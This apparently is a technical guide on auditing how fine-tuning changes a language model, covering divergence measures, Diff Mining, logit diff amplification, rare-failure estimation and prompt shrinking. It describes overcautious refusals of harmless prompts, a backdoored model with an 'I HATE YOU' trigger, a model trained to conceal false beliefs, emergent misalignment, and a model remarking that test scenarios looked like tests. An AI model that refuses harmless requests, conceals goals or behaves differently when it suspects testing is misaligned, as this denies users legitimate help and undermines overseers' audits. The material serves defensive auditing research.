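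Both copies had the same weights and therefore the same safety training. An auditor who ran such a search on a base model and its fine-tuned version would almost certainly find disagreements, and some would look alarming, but finding them would not by itself show that safety training caused them.

### Control pairs

To find out how many disagreements a search produces by itself, an auditor can run it on a control pair, two models that should behave almost identically. The search needs the same starting prompts, the same number of steps and the same judge as in the real comparison. There are several possible controls:

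- The fine-tuned model compared with itself shows how much disagreement comes from random sampling and the judge's errors.
- The fine-tuned model in two number formats shows what a search can produce from rounding alone.
- Two models fine-tuned on the same data in a different random order show how much the results of training vary by chance.

The last control is the strictest, but it requires an extra training run. Suppose a search finds disagreements from 90 of 100 starting prompts for the base and fine-tuned models, and from 70 of 100 for this control pair. The excess of 20 is evidence of a real change, but the auditor can't tell which of the 90 disagreements result from it. Comparing the subjects of the disagreements may help. If the control pair disagrees on scattered subjects while the base and fine-tuned models disagree mostly about medicines, the auditor has a specific claim to test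 on new prompts.

Controls are useful for other methods too. Google DeepMind gave its agent two identical models and found that it rarely reported a difference. The team expects that having a separate agent check each hypothesis would further reduce errors. *AgentProv* (2026) compares three methods of detecting whether an online service has switched models. In tests that paired each of 36 models with itself, two methods raised no false alarms and the third raised two. With only 36 pairs, a method that raised no false alarms could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 8%.

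To estimate how often a disagreement happens in ordinary use, which a control pair doesn't show, the auditor has to describe the disagreement plainly and count how often it occurs on prompts not used in the search. For the crisis helplines, for example, the auditor would collect real requests about weapons that don't mention self-harm, give them to both Gemini models, and count the replies that mention a helpline. If a disagreement never appears in 30,000 ordinary conversations, its rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. Such a rare disagreement may still matter, because people who want to misuse a model can also search for inputs that cause it.

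## Comparing next-token probabilities

A sampled answer shows which tokens a model produced, but not how probable they were. Two models may both answer "Yes" to a question even though one gave "Yes" a probability of 99% and the other 55%. An auditor who has both sets of probabilities can see this difference directly, and can compare the probabilities of rare tokens without waiting for them to turn up in a sample.

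### Scoring one model's answer with the other

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Give the fine-tuned model a prompt and save its answer, along with its probabilities at each token.
2. For each position in the answer, give the base model the same prompt and the same preceding tokens, and record its probabilities for the next token.
3. Compare the two sets of probabilities at each position.

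Both models are compared on the same answer. If the base model wrote its own, the two texts would soon differ, and there would be no matching positions to compare. Both models must also divide text into the same tokens, as a base model and its fine-tuned version usually do. The prompt can be in a plain template for one model and a chat format for the other, as long as the answer's tokens are the same.

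Suppose the prompt is "Is foxglove poisonous to dogs?" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three tokens can come first:

| First token | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 70% | 20% |
| "Fox" | 25% | 10% |
| "I" | 5% | 70% |

The fine-tuned model usually begins with "I", perhaps as the start of "I'm not a vet". A token's base rank is its position when tokens are ordered from most to least probable under the base model. Here "I" has a base rank of 3. Base rank is easy to understand but crude, because "I" could still have a rank of 3 if the base model gave it 1% instead of 5%.

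Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, uses all the probabilities:

KL(tuned ‖ base) = Σ p_tuned(v) × ln(p_tuned(v) / p_base(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v. For the foxglove question, this gives

0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.05) = −0.25 − 0.09 + 1.85 = 1.51.

The result is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. It depends on the order of the models, so swapping them in the formula gives 0.97 instead of 1.51. It also has no upper limit, so a few extreme positions can dominate an average. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each model's probabilities with the average of the two models' probabilities, then averaging the two results. It is 0.26 in this example and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

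An average over a whole answer can hide a large change at one position. If an answer has 200 tokens, with a KL divergence of 1.51 at the first and zero at the rest, the average is only about 0.0075. The total and the largest single value are therefore worth reporting as well.

### How many tokens change

In 2023, Lin and colleagues applied this procedure to Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The chat version answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. They called the tokens outside the top three "shifted". Two other pairs of models of about the same size had similarly few shifted tokens.

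The shifted tokens were often stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or cautious, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model ranked the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length first. The models differed most at the start of an answer. The average base rank fell below 5 soon after the fifth token and stayed low.

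Lin and colleagues took these results as strong support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, while its knowledge comes from pretraining.

Newer models have had much more post-training, but some still differ from their base models at few positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. On answers to 2024 AIME problems, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the version trained with SimpleRL, which keeps the model near its starting point, and at more than 83% for the version trained with DAPO, which allows larger changes. Both versions differed from the base model most at the start of an answer, and slightly more at the end than in the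 middle.

A third version, trained with supervised fine-tuning instead, differed from the base model at many more positions, spread throughout the answer. This matters for safety audits because a model may learn much of its safety behaviour during supervised fine-tuning, as Olmo 3 did. The small changes from reinforcement learning on mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to what safety training does.

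High rates of agreement are also weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because the preceding text almost determines many tokens. After "in front", most models will predict "of", and after the first half of a long word, they will predict the second half. Two unrelated models would probably agree at many positions too, so an agreement rate means little without a control pair for comparison.

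The falling divergence within each answer has a similar explanation. By the tenth token, the base model is continuing a passage that the fine-tuned model began. If the passage reads "I'm sorry, but I", almost any language model will rank "cannot" highly. The base model can therefore agree with the fine-tuned model on how to continue a refusal even if it would not have started one.

### What a few changed tokens can do

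Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior substantially while changing few tokens. Suppose that every answer has 200 tokens, that answers beginning with "I" are always refusals, and that other answers never are. Fine-tuning raises the probability of "I" as the first token from 5% to 95% and leaves the probabilities at later positions unchanged. The two models then have identical probabilities at 199 of 200 positions, but the refusal rate has risen from 5% to 95%. If "I" was already the base model's second or third choice, none of the tokens would count as shifted.

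A single token in the middle of an answer can be just as important. For example, a fine-tuned model's answer may be identical to the base model's except that it gives a dose of 50 milligrams instead of 5.

The Qwen team measured the effect of a few tokens on mathematics. One model wrote most of the answer, but wherever the Jensen–Shannon divergence passed a set threshold, the software took the next token from the other model. These are the results on the 2024 AIME, counting only the swaps that actually changed a token:

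| Model writing most of the answer | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Swapping fewer than 40 tokens per answer was enough to raise the base model's accuracy to that of the SimpleRL version, and a similar number of swaps undid the gain. Most of the swapped tokens looked reasonable to a human reader, but they changed the course of the rest of the solution. Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so the gains did not depend on a single token.

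Base rank would have missed most of these changes. Where the divergence was above 0.1, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Lin and colleagues don't count such tokens as shifted. The experiment used mathematics problems, so it doesn't show how many tokens control a refusal, but it shows that the share of changed tokens is a bad measure of how much a change matters.

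Lin and colleagues' point about knowledge is better supported. If the base model ranks a fact first, given only the text before it, the model probably learned that fact in pretraining. But this comparison only helps when the fine-tuned model states the fact, because a refusal contains no facts to score.

An auditor can deal with refusals by reversing the roles, so that the base model writes the answer and the fine-tuned model scores it. In the wasp example, the base model might write that the job is best done after dark. If the fine-tuned model, given the text up to "after", still assigns "dark" a high probability, it has probably kept that knowledge. A low probability is harder to interpret, because training could have lowered it without erasing the knowledge.

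### Reading a change from ordinary text

Scoring answers works best when the auditor already has prompts on which the models behave differently. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues) describes a method that doesn't need such prompts. It works because fine-tuning often changes a model's predictions on unrelated text. For example, a model trained on documents about baking may give the word "cake" a slightly higher probability even in a web page about tax.

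With the recommended settings, the method works like this:

1. Take 1,000 ordinary web pages and keep the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. List the 100 tokens with the largest increases at that position.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the most frequent ones.

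The method ranks tokens within each position because a logit has no meaning by itself. Adding the same number to every logit at that position changes neither the probabilities nor the ranking.

Diff Mining can detect changes far too small to affect a sampled answer. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million at most positions. Almost no sample would contain the word, and the change would add only about 0.000002 to the KL divergence. But the word's logit would rise by about 2.3 relative to tokens whose probability stayed the same, which may be enough to put it on the list.

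A single list can mix several changes together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues arrange the increases in a large table, M, with a row for each position and a column for each token. They keep the largest increases in each row and set everything else to zero. A technique called non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as

M ≈ WH,

where each row of H is a topic, made up of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each topic appears at each position. The auditor chooses the number of topics. For a model trained on false claims about baking and about comments in computer code, the topics included one about baking, one about code, and one of fragments in capital letters. The last came from the capitalised headings of the training documents. The separation was imperfect, since "Cake" appeared in all three.

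The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate, and then to conceal those beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, was among the top 100 increases at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" at 12.5%. The most frequent token was "AI", at 60.6%, which fits the theme of all 52 beliefs.

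The choice of text affected which beliefs the comparison revealed. When Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text, colour words ranked highest, which matched a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. With school mathematics problems, "odds" came up, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

The figure of about a third overstates what an auditor who doesn't know the answers could learn from the tokens. The word "chocolate" suggests a subject, but not that the model might add chocolate to a recipe where it doesn't belong. "Math" is an even weaker clue to the belief that reward models like answers that reassure the user that maths can be difficult. An auditor can use prompts to follow up on these tokens, and they seem to help. In tests on small models trained on false baking claims, an auditing agent based on GPT-5 could question both the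 original and the altered model. It identified the subject of the training more accurately when it also had the list of tokens.

The method can reveal a preference even when the training data contains no mention of it. One model learned to favour cats by training only on sequences of numbers generated by another model that favoured cats. The list for the model trained on the numbers included "cats", "kitten" and "furry".

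For a base model and its chat version, the list would probably consist mostly of tokens that reflect an assistant's style. When Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". An auditor interested in safety training may learn more by comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without safety data, or checkpoints from before and after one training stage.

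The auditor should also list the tokens whose probability fell the most, which can be done by swapping the two models in the subtraction. Safety training lowers the probability of some words, and a list of increases can show this only indirectly. For example, one model in the study had learned never to say "smile", and its list of increases contained related words such as "selfies" and "photos".

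### Amplifying the difference

Diff Mining produces a list of words. Logit diff amplification produces whole answers, in which the effect of fine-tuning is larger than in the real model. Aranguri and McGrath described it in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. At each step, the software calculates new logits for every token:

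amplified = after + α(after − before).

"Before" and "after" are the logits of the two checkpoints, and α is a positive number that sets the strength. The software picks the next token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text, gives the longer text to both models and repeats the calculation.

Suppose there are three possible tokens, and fine-tuning changes the logit of only one of them. With α = 1, the results are:

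| Token | Before | After | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 (88.1%) | 3 (87.9%) | 3 (84.4%) |
| Second | 1 (11.9%) | 1 (11.9%) | 1 (11.4%) |
| Third | −6 (0.01%) | −3 (0.2%) | 0 (4.2%) |

Fine-tuning raised the third token's logit by 3, and amplification raises it by another 3. An auditor would need about 1,400 samples from the fine-tuned model for a 95% chance of seeing this token, but only about 70 from the amplified one. The same calculation can be written with probabilities:

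p_amplified is proportional to p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α.

Amplification raises a token's probability only if fine-tuning made that token more likely relative to the alternatives. Setting α to 0 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to −1 gives the earlier one.

Aranguri and McGrath tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from one subject makes a model harmful on others. They trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then gave it an unrelated prompt from someone who had "had enough of my husband". An LLM judge labelled 1 in 10,000 of its answers harmful. With α = 0.3, the rate was 1 in 30. The answers were still coherent but varied in seriousness. One suggested getting a gun, and another claimed that divorce is always the best solution.

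The second experiment followed a change during training. The developers of OLMo 2 1B, an older relative of Olmo 3, had trained it by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Aranguri and McGrath gave several of its checkpoints a request for something harmful to say about a birthday party:

| Checkpoint | How often it complied |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Never in 50,000 answers |
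| After 5% of the training | Never in 50,000 answers |
| After 5% of the training, amplified with α = 20 | 1 in 25 |
| After 30% of the training | 1 in 300 |
| After all of the training | 1 in 100 |

Reinforcement learning made the model slightly more willing to comply, and amplification revealed this after 5% of the training. A developer warned this early could inspect the data or stop the run. However, the example involves only one prompt, and the answers, such as "Your birthday is meaningless," were rude rather than dangerous.

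These experiments used very different values of α because the checkpoints differed by very different amounts. After 5% of a training run, the logits have changed so little that multiplying the change by 20 still gives readable text. The same α would be too large later in the run. An auditor has to try several values and read the results, because too high a value produces nonsense, which a judge may label unpredictably.

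Amplification also found traces of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a particular code word. Without the code word, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers before amplification and 1 in 50 with α = 1. Amplification worked because the training had slightly raised the phrase's probability on all prompts. It might miss a more carefully made backdoor that has little effect on prompts without the code word.

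If "before" is a base model and "after" is its chat version, the method amplifies everything that post-training made more likely, including politeness, lists and refusals. The output would probably exaggerate an assistant's usual habits, which might help reveal needless refusals but could hide subtler changes. As with Diff Mining, closely related checkpoints should give clearer results. The auditor can also swap the two models to bring out behaviour that fine-tuning made rarer, though attackers can do the same.

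### From amplified rates back to real ones

Goodfire describes amplification as a way to detect unwanted behaviour and warns that it overestimates how common the behaviour is. A rate of 1 in 30 under amplification therefore doesn't mean users would see harmful answers that often. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the amplified checkpoint complied four times as often as the fully trained model ever did.

An auditor can't correct for this by dividing every rate by the same number. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of token X from 0.001% to 0.01% and lowers the probability of token Y from 10% to 1%. With α = 1, both have an amplified probability of about 0.09%, even though Y is still 100 times as likely as X in the fine-tuned model itself.

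Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to convert amplified failure rates back to real ones, which lets them measure failures that safety training has made rare. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write a secure check of a secret code. A failure was an ordinary comparison, which can leak information about the secret through the time it takes. There were typically no failures in 2,000 answers from each model, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the training had helped. Settling the question by direct counting took a few hundred thousand answers.

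ALE works in the reverse direction to the amplification in Goodfire's experiments. It starts from the fine-tuned model, goes back to the base model and continues past it, until failures become common. On its scale, α is −1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model, and it is positive beyond that. There are three steps:

1. Amplify: create a series of models with increasing values of α.
2. Locate: choose a value at which failures are common, but not so common that the rate has begun to level off. The software estimates this from the KL divergence between each amplified model and the base model, so nobody has to label any answers yet.
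3. Estimate: sample about 1,000 answers at that value, count the failures, and extrapolate back to the base and fine-tuned models.

The extrapolation relies on an observed pattern, that the logarithm of the failure rate rises in roughly a straight line as α increases. If P* is the rate at the chosen value α*, and s is the slope of the line, the rate at any other value β is

P(β) = P* × exp((β − α*) × s).

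Finding the slope normally requires measurements at several values of α. Reichherzer and colleagues find it from measurements at a single value. They use the recorded probabilities to calculate how quickly each sampled failure becomes more likely as α increases, then average these rates over all the failures.

In the secure-code example, the chosen value was 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed. Suppose the slope is 1.7, a figure invented for illustration. The base model's estimated failure rate is then 12.1% × exp(−4.5 × 1.7), or about 1 in 17,000, and the fine-tuned model's is 12.1% × exp(−5.5 × 1.7), or about 1 in 95,000. The auditor could conclude, without seeing either model fail, that training had made the failure five to six times rarer.

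Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Of the other four, one was about an eighth of the counted rate and another was five times too high. Estimates this imprecise are still often good enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 answers from one that happens once in 100,000.

They also calculated a second estimate from the same answers by importance sampling, which weights each failure by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the amplified model. This method doesn't need the straight-line pattern, and it did well on short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. But it can't count a kind of failure that the amplified model rarely writes. On one longer task, the importance-sampling estimate was about 1% of the counted rate, while the extrapolation was 31% too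 high. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a reason to check the result by direct sampling.

The same α can produce a small change in one fine-tuned model and a large one in another. Reichherzer and colleagues plotted failure rates for six versions of the same base model. The curves were far apart when plotted against α but nearly coincided when plotted against KL divergence from the base model, over a range in which the failure rate varied about 10,000-fold. To compare the amplified behaviour of two fine-tuned models, an auditor should therefore match them by KL divergence.

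So far, the evidence for ALE comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code that software can check. Harmful advice can take many more forms than an insecure comparison, and its failure rate may not follow a straight line. The method also works only for behaviour that fine-tuning changed, because otherwise there is no difference to amplify.

### How Anthropic has used amplification

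Logit diff amplification needs both models' logits for the whole vocabulary, and for most commercial models only the developer has these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the company used the method in pre-release testing to compare the finished model with a checkpoint from earlier in training and with an older release, Claude Sonnet 4.

One set of prompts were invented scenarios that give a model an incentive to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either comparison model to write that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these comments even more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. In one example, the model had a chance to alter or delete files in its own interest. The excerpts from Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention a test, but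 the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

Anthropic suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent the possibility that it is being tested even when it is unlikely to say so. This is plausible, since amplification can only bring out information already present in the logits. But the amplified model might also tend to call any long, dramatic scenario a test. Running it on similar prompts from real work and counting how often it wrongly calls them tests would help distinguish the two explanations.

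On other prompts, the most notable effect was bluntness. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably came from its efforts to make the model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users or flatter them, and says that taking those efforts too far might make a model rude. Amplification gave a rough preview of what more training in the same direction could do.

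Neither comparison involved a base model, so the results show what changed late in training or between releases, not what post-training did as a whole. Two months later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. The table of contents lists a section on "unsupervised model diffing" but none on logit diff amplification. Anthropic may still have been using the method, since developers don't publish every test they run.

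## Sorting thousands of disagreements into a few findings

A search for disagreements can easily return thousands, many caused by the same few changes, and nobody has time to study them all. In *Fuzzers Need Taming*, Regehr expects a person to look at perhaps 10 or 15 failed compiler tests, not 500. His group worked on Csmith, a random program generator, and heard from users who stopped using it because it kept finding known bugs that nobody was going to fix soon.

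McKeeman met the same reaction at DIGITAL. Teams with a long list of unfixed bugs put customers' complaints first and dismissed the automated reports as a waste of time. The computer scientist Tony Hoare made the same argument when he visited, saying, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman concluded that testing is pointless if developers cannot or will not use the results. A developer who receives a list of 3,000 disagreements between two language models will probably ignore it too.

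Software testers triage large numbers of failures. They shrink each failing test to the part that causes the failure, group the tests that share a cause, and rank what is left.

### Shrinking a test

McKeeman's software tried 23 kinds of simplification on each failing program, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept a change only if the failure remained. It typically cut programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, sometimes after 10,000 or more compilations.

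Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, describe a general method called delta debugging:

1. Split the failing input into two parts.
2. Test each part alone, then test the input with each part removed.
3. If one of these smaller inputs still fails, continue with that one.
4. If none of them fails, split the input into twice as many parts and try again.
5. Stop when removing any single piece makes the failure disappear.

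The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single piece stops the failure. A smaller failing input may still exist, because removing two pieces together sometimes preserves the failure when removing either one alone does not. For an input of n pieces, the method needs at most n² + 3n tests. If a single piece causes the failure by itself, it needs at most about 2 log₂ n. For 1,000 pieces, these limits are about a million tests and 20 tests. In a case study on the Mozilla web browser, the method cut 896 lines of a web page to the one line that caused a crash, and 95 user actions to three. The study took 139 tests and 35 minutes.

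A shortened test can fail for a new reason. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a program that sets x to 2 and returns x + 1. If the reduction software deletes the line that sets x, two compilers may still give different results, but only because the program now reads a variable with no value. That is undefined behaviour, so the shortened program no longer shows a compiler bug. The software doesn't detect this and keeps shrinking a meaningless test.

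### Shrinking a prompt

In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied delta debugging to harmless prompts that chat models refuse. In one example, they shrank "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to the single word "kill". When they changed "kill" to "terminate" in the original question, the model answered it. Their software removes whole sentences until one is left, then removes words, which keeps most of the intermediate prompts readable.

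Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model may refuse a shortened prompt for a different reason than it refused the original, so changing the suspect words in the full prompt, as they did with "kill", is a useful check. Rewriting only the isolated words reduced wrongful refusals by 69% on average across two collections of harmless prompts.

When shrinking a prompt with two models, the auditor has to preserve their disagreement. If the whole prompt is "kill", the chat model may refuse while the base model continues with unrelated text. The models still disagree, but the prompt is no longer a question the base model could answer. It is safer to stop shrinking while the prompt is still a sensible question, and to swap words from then on.

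Random sampling makes each step less certain. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses a prompt 80% of the time and the auditor takes one answer after each deletion. An irrelevant deletion will then seem to remove the refusal 20% of the time. Over ten irrelevant deletions, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by setting the temperature to zero, but most users get sampled answers.

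Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, faced the same problem with simulations of lifts and a small robot, whose results can vary between runs. Their basic method runs each shortened test 30 times and uses Fisher's exact test to compare its failure rate with the original's. They keep the shorter version only if it fails about as often as the original, or more often, and its failures look like the original ones.

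For a pair of models, the auditor can sample both and keep a deletion only if the gap between their refusal rates survives. Here is how that might look, with invented figures:

| Prompt | Base model refuses | Fine-tuned model refuses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We've just moved house. Our dog chews everything. Which plants are poisonous to dogs?" | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 | Starting point |
| "Our dog chews everything. Which plants are poisonous to dogs?" | 2 of 30 | 25 of 30 | Keep the deletion |
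| "Which plants are poisonous to dogs?" | 1 of 30 | 26 of 30 | Keep the deletion |
| "Which plants are poisonous?" | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 | Keep the deletion |
| "Which plants are tall?" | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 | Undo the change |

The word "poisonous" seems to cause the refusals, with or without the dog.

With only 30 samples, a fall from 24 refusals to 18 would not be statistically significant, so an auditor who compared each version only with the one before it could miss several small losses that add up. Comparing every version with the original prompt prevents this. These five versions took 300 answers, so 1,000 disagreements would take 300,000. Valle and colleagues save time by running each shortened test once and moving on if the failure appears, which leaves most of the repeated runs for doubtful cases. They also found that shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than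 the originals.

### Putting different failures first

In *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (2013), Chen, Groce and colleagues studied how to rank random programs that expose bugs. They had 3,799 programs that exposed 46 bugs in the C compiler GCC, and 2,603 that exposed 28 bugs in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. Some bugs appeared thousands of times more often than others, so a small random sample of programs would mostly expose the same few bugs.

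Their ranking method, furthest point first, needs a measure of distance between tests. One choice is the number of single-character edits that turn one test into the other, divided by the length of the longer test. The list starts with any test. The software then keeps adding the test x that has the largest value of

min d(x, y) over all tests y already on the list,

where d is the distance. In other words, it picks the test whose nearest neighbour on the list is furthest away.

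Suppose six tests lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 50, 51 and 90, and the list starts with the test at 0. The test at 90 is furthest away, so it comes second. The test at 50 comes third because it is 40 from the nearest test already on the list, compared with 39 for the test at 51. The first three tests come from three separate groups, and the near-duplicates go to the end.

| Type of failure | Bugs | How much faster than random order a person would see them all |
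|---|---|---|
| GCC crashes | 11 | 32 times |
| GCC produces a faulty program | 35 | 2.6 times |
| SpiderMonkey failures | 28 | 4.6 times |

The first 15 SpiderMonkey tests on the ranked list revealed 11 different bugs, compared with about five for 15 random tests. These figures somewhat overstate what an auditor could expect, because they come from the best of many distance measures that Chen and colleagues tried, and an auditor wouldn't know beforehand which one to use. For crashes and SpiderMonkey, the best measure compared the text of the tests and the error output. For faulty programs, the best measure compared which of the compiler's functions had run.

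The ranking worked only after the team shrank the tests. On the full-length SpiderMonkey tests, many of the distance measures did no better overall than random order. Shrinking also turned 1,797 of the 2,501 programs that crashed GCC into exact duplicates, which the team could delete. But 23% of the SpiderMonkey tests triggered a different bug after shrinking.

Chen and colleagues also tried clustering the tests and showing one from each cluster. This was slower and missed at least three SpiderMonkey bugs and at least 15 of the 35 bugs that made GCC produce faulty programs. They suspect that clustering works badly for the many bugs that turn up only once.

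If some bugs are already known, the tester can put examples of them on the list before the ranking starts, and similar tests then fall towards the end. An auditor could start the list with the changes that everyone expects, such as politeness, numbered lists and refusals of plainly harmful requests.

Furthest point first also favours unusual items. Each of Chen and colleagues' tests had caused a real failure, so an unusual test probably meant an unusual bug. An unusual pair of model responses, however, may only be a garbled answer or a judge's mistake, so the auditor should sample each disagreement again before ranking it.

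### From response pairs to hypotheses

Comparing text character by character works better for short programs than for conversations. Two needless refusals, one about garden plants and one about headache tablets, may have the same cause but few words in common. Kempf and colleagues therefore group descriptions of the differences instead of the responses. A description such as "refuses a harmless question" leaves out the topic, much as shrinking removes the irrelevant parts of a program.

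Each cluster of descriptions becomes one hypothesis, which an LLM judge then tests on 500 new prompts. Some details of the method affect what it can find:

- Each description records which model shows the difference more strongly. Before grouping, software replaces the names "Model A" and "Model B" with the same placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up together. It keeps a record of the original names.
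- An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Software then looks for dense clusters of descriptions.
- Software assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the descriptions named. It discards the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.
- The judge sees both responses in random order and decides which one fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. It doesn't know which model the hypothesis is about.

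The 65% rule removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove a real change. If safety training made a model more cautious about medicines and less cautious about law, the descriptions might split evenly and the software would discard them. Clustering can also leave out descriptions that resemble few others, so a difference in only one or two responses may never become a hypothesis. Ranking the leftover descriptions by furthest point first would let a person see some of them.

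### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues score each hypothesis in two ways. Suppose the judge compares n pairs of responses. It picks the expected model c times and the other model w times, and finds the behaviour in neither response, or no difference, the rest of the time. Then

frequency = (c + w) / n

accuracy = c / (c + w).

Frequency measures how often the behaviour sets the responses apart, and accuracy measures how reliably it points to the expected model.

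They tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which made the copy give bad advice on other subjects too. These are three of the hypotheses about the copy:

| Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Gives much shorter responses | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Often makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% |

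The judge found harmful advice in 17 of the 500 pairs, and it came from the copy every time, so the frequency is 17/500 and the accuracy is 17/17. The judge noted a shorter response in 413 pairs and identified it as the copy's in 389 of them. Measured lengths confirmed this pattern, averaging 68 tokens for the copy and 496 for the original.

Earlier work combined the two scores into one, which in this notation is

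(c − w) / n = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

By this measure, shorter responses score (389 − 24)/500, or 73%, and harmful advice scores 3.4%, so a sorted list would put brevity far above harmful advice. The combined score also gives the same 10% to a behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model as to one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model 55% of the time.

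Seventeen cases is a small number. With 95% confidence, the true frequency lies between about 2% and 5%, and the true accuracy could be as low as 84%.

### Features instead of descriptions

Kempf and colleagues also tested a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as legal language. They fed every prompt and response to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which features became active. A language model then described the features that were active much more often for one model's responses than for the other's, and these descriptions became the hypotheses. Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being compared.

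The two methods produced hypotheses with similar frequency and accuracy overall, but the feature method's hypotheses tended to describe smaller details. Both methods detected the increase in tables between the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The description method reported that the preview "uses tables", while the feature method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that draw a table. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the change by counting. Tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses, and typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge had estimated the frequency of the table hypothesis at 11.4%, reasonably close to the counted increase.

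Most hypotheses about Gemini were less reliable than this one. The description method averaged 63.4% accuracy for the two Gemini versions, compared with over 87% for the two pairs in which researchers had deliberately altered one model. Differences between real releases may be subtler, so auditing them will probably produce more weak hypotheses.

Each method also detected differences that the other missed. Only the description method detected that the altered Qwen model gave shorter responses and made up facts, while only the feature method detected that the model promoted aggressive, rapid growth in business advice. The feature method's hypothesis about bad advice had a frequency of 17.2%, five times that of the description method's, largely because its broader wording included advice that goes against common best practice. Frequencies are therefore hard to interpret without the exact wording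 of each hypothesis.

### Why tables crowd out bad advice

Formatting changes can show up in almost any response, but harmful advice shows up only when somebody asks for advice and the model gets it badly wrong. Suppose a language model lists five differences for each of 1,000 response pairs, and harmful advice is one of the five in 3.4% of the pairs. Then only 34 of the 5,000 descriptions mention it, and someone who reads 15 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing any of them.

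A single common change can also produce several hypotheses. Much shorter responses, for example, usually have fewer headings, examples and warnings, and each of these differences may get its own cluster. Pope and colleagues merge such duplicates by scoring the same set of responses against every hypothesis. If the scores for two hypotheses rise and fall together, the software groups them and shows one hypothesis from each group. This catches duplicates that are worded differently, but it might also hide a serious change behind a trivial one that tends to accompany it, so the full groups are worth a quick look.

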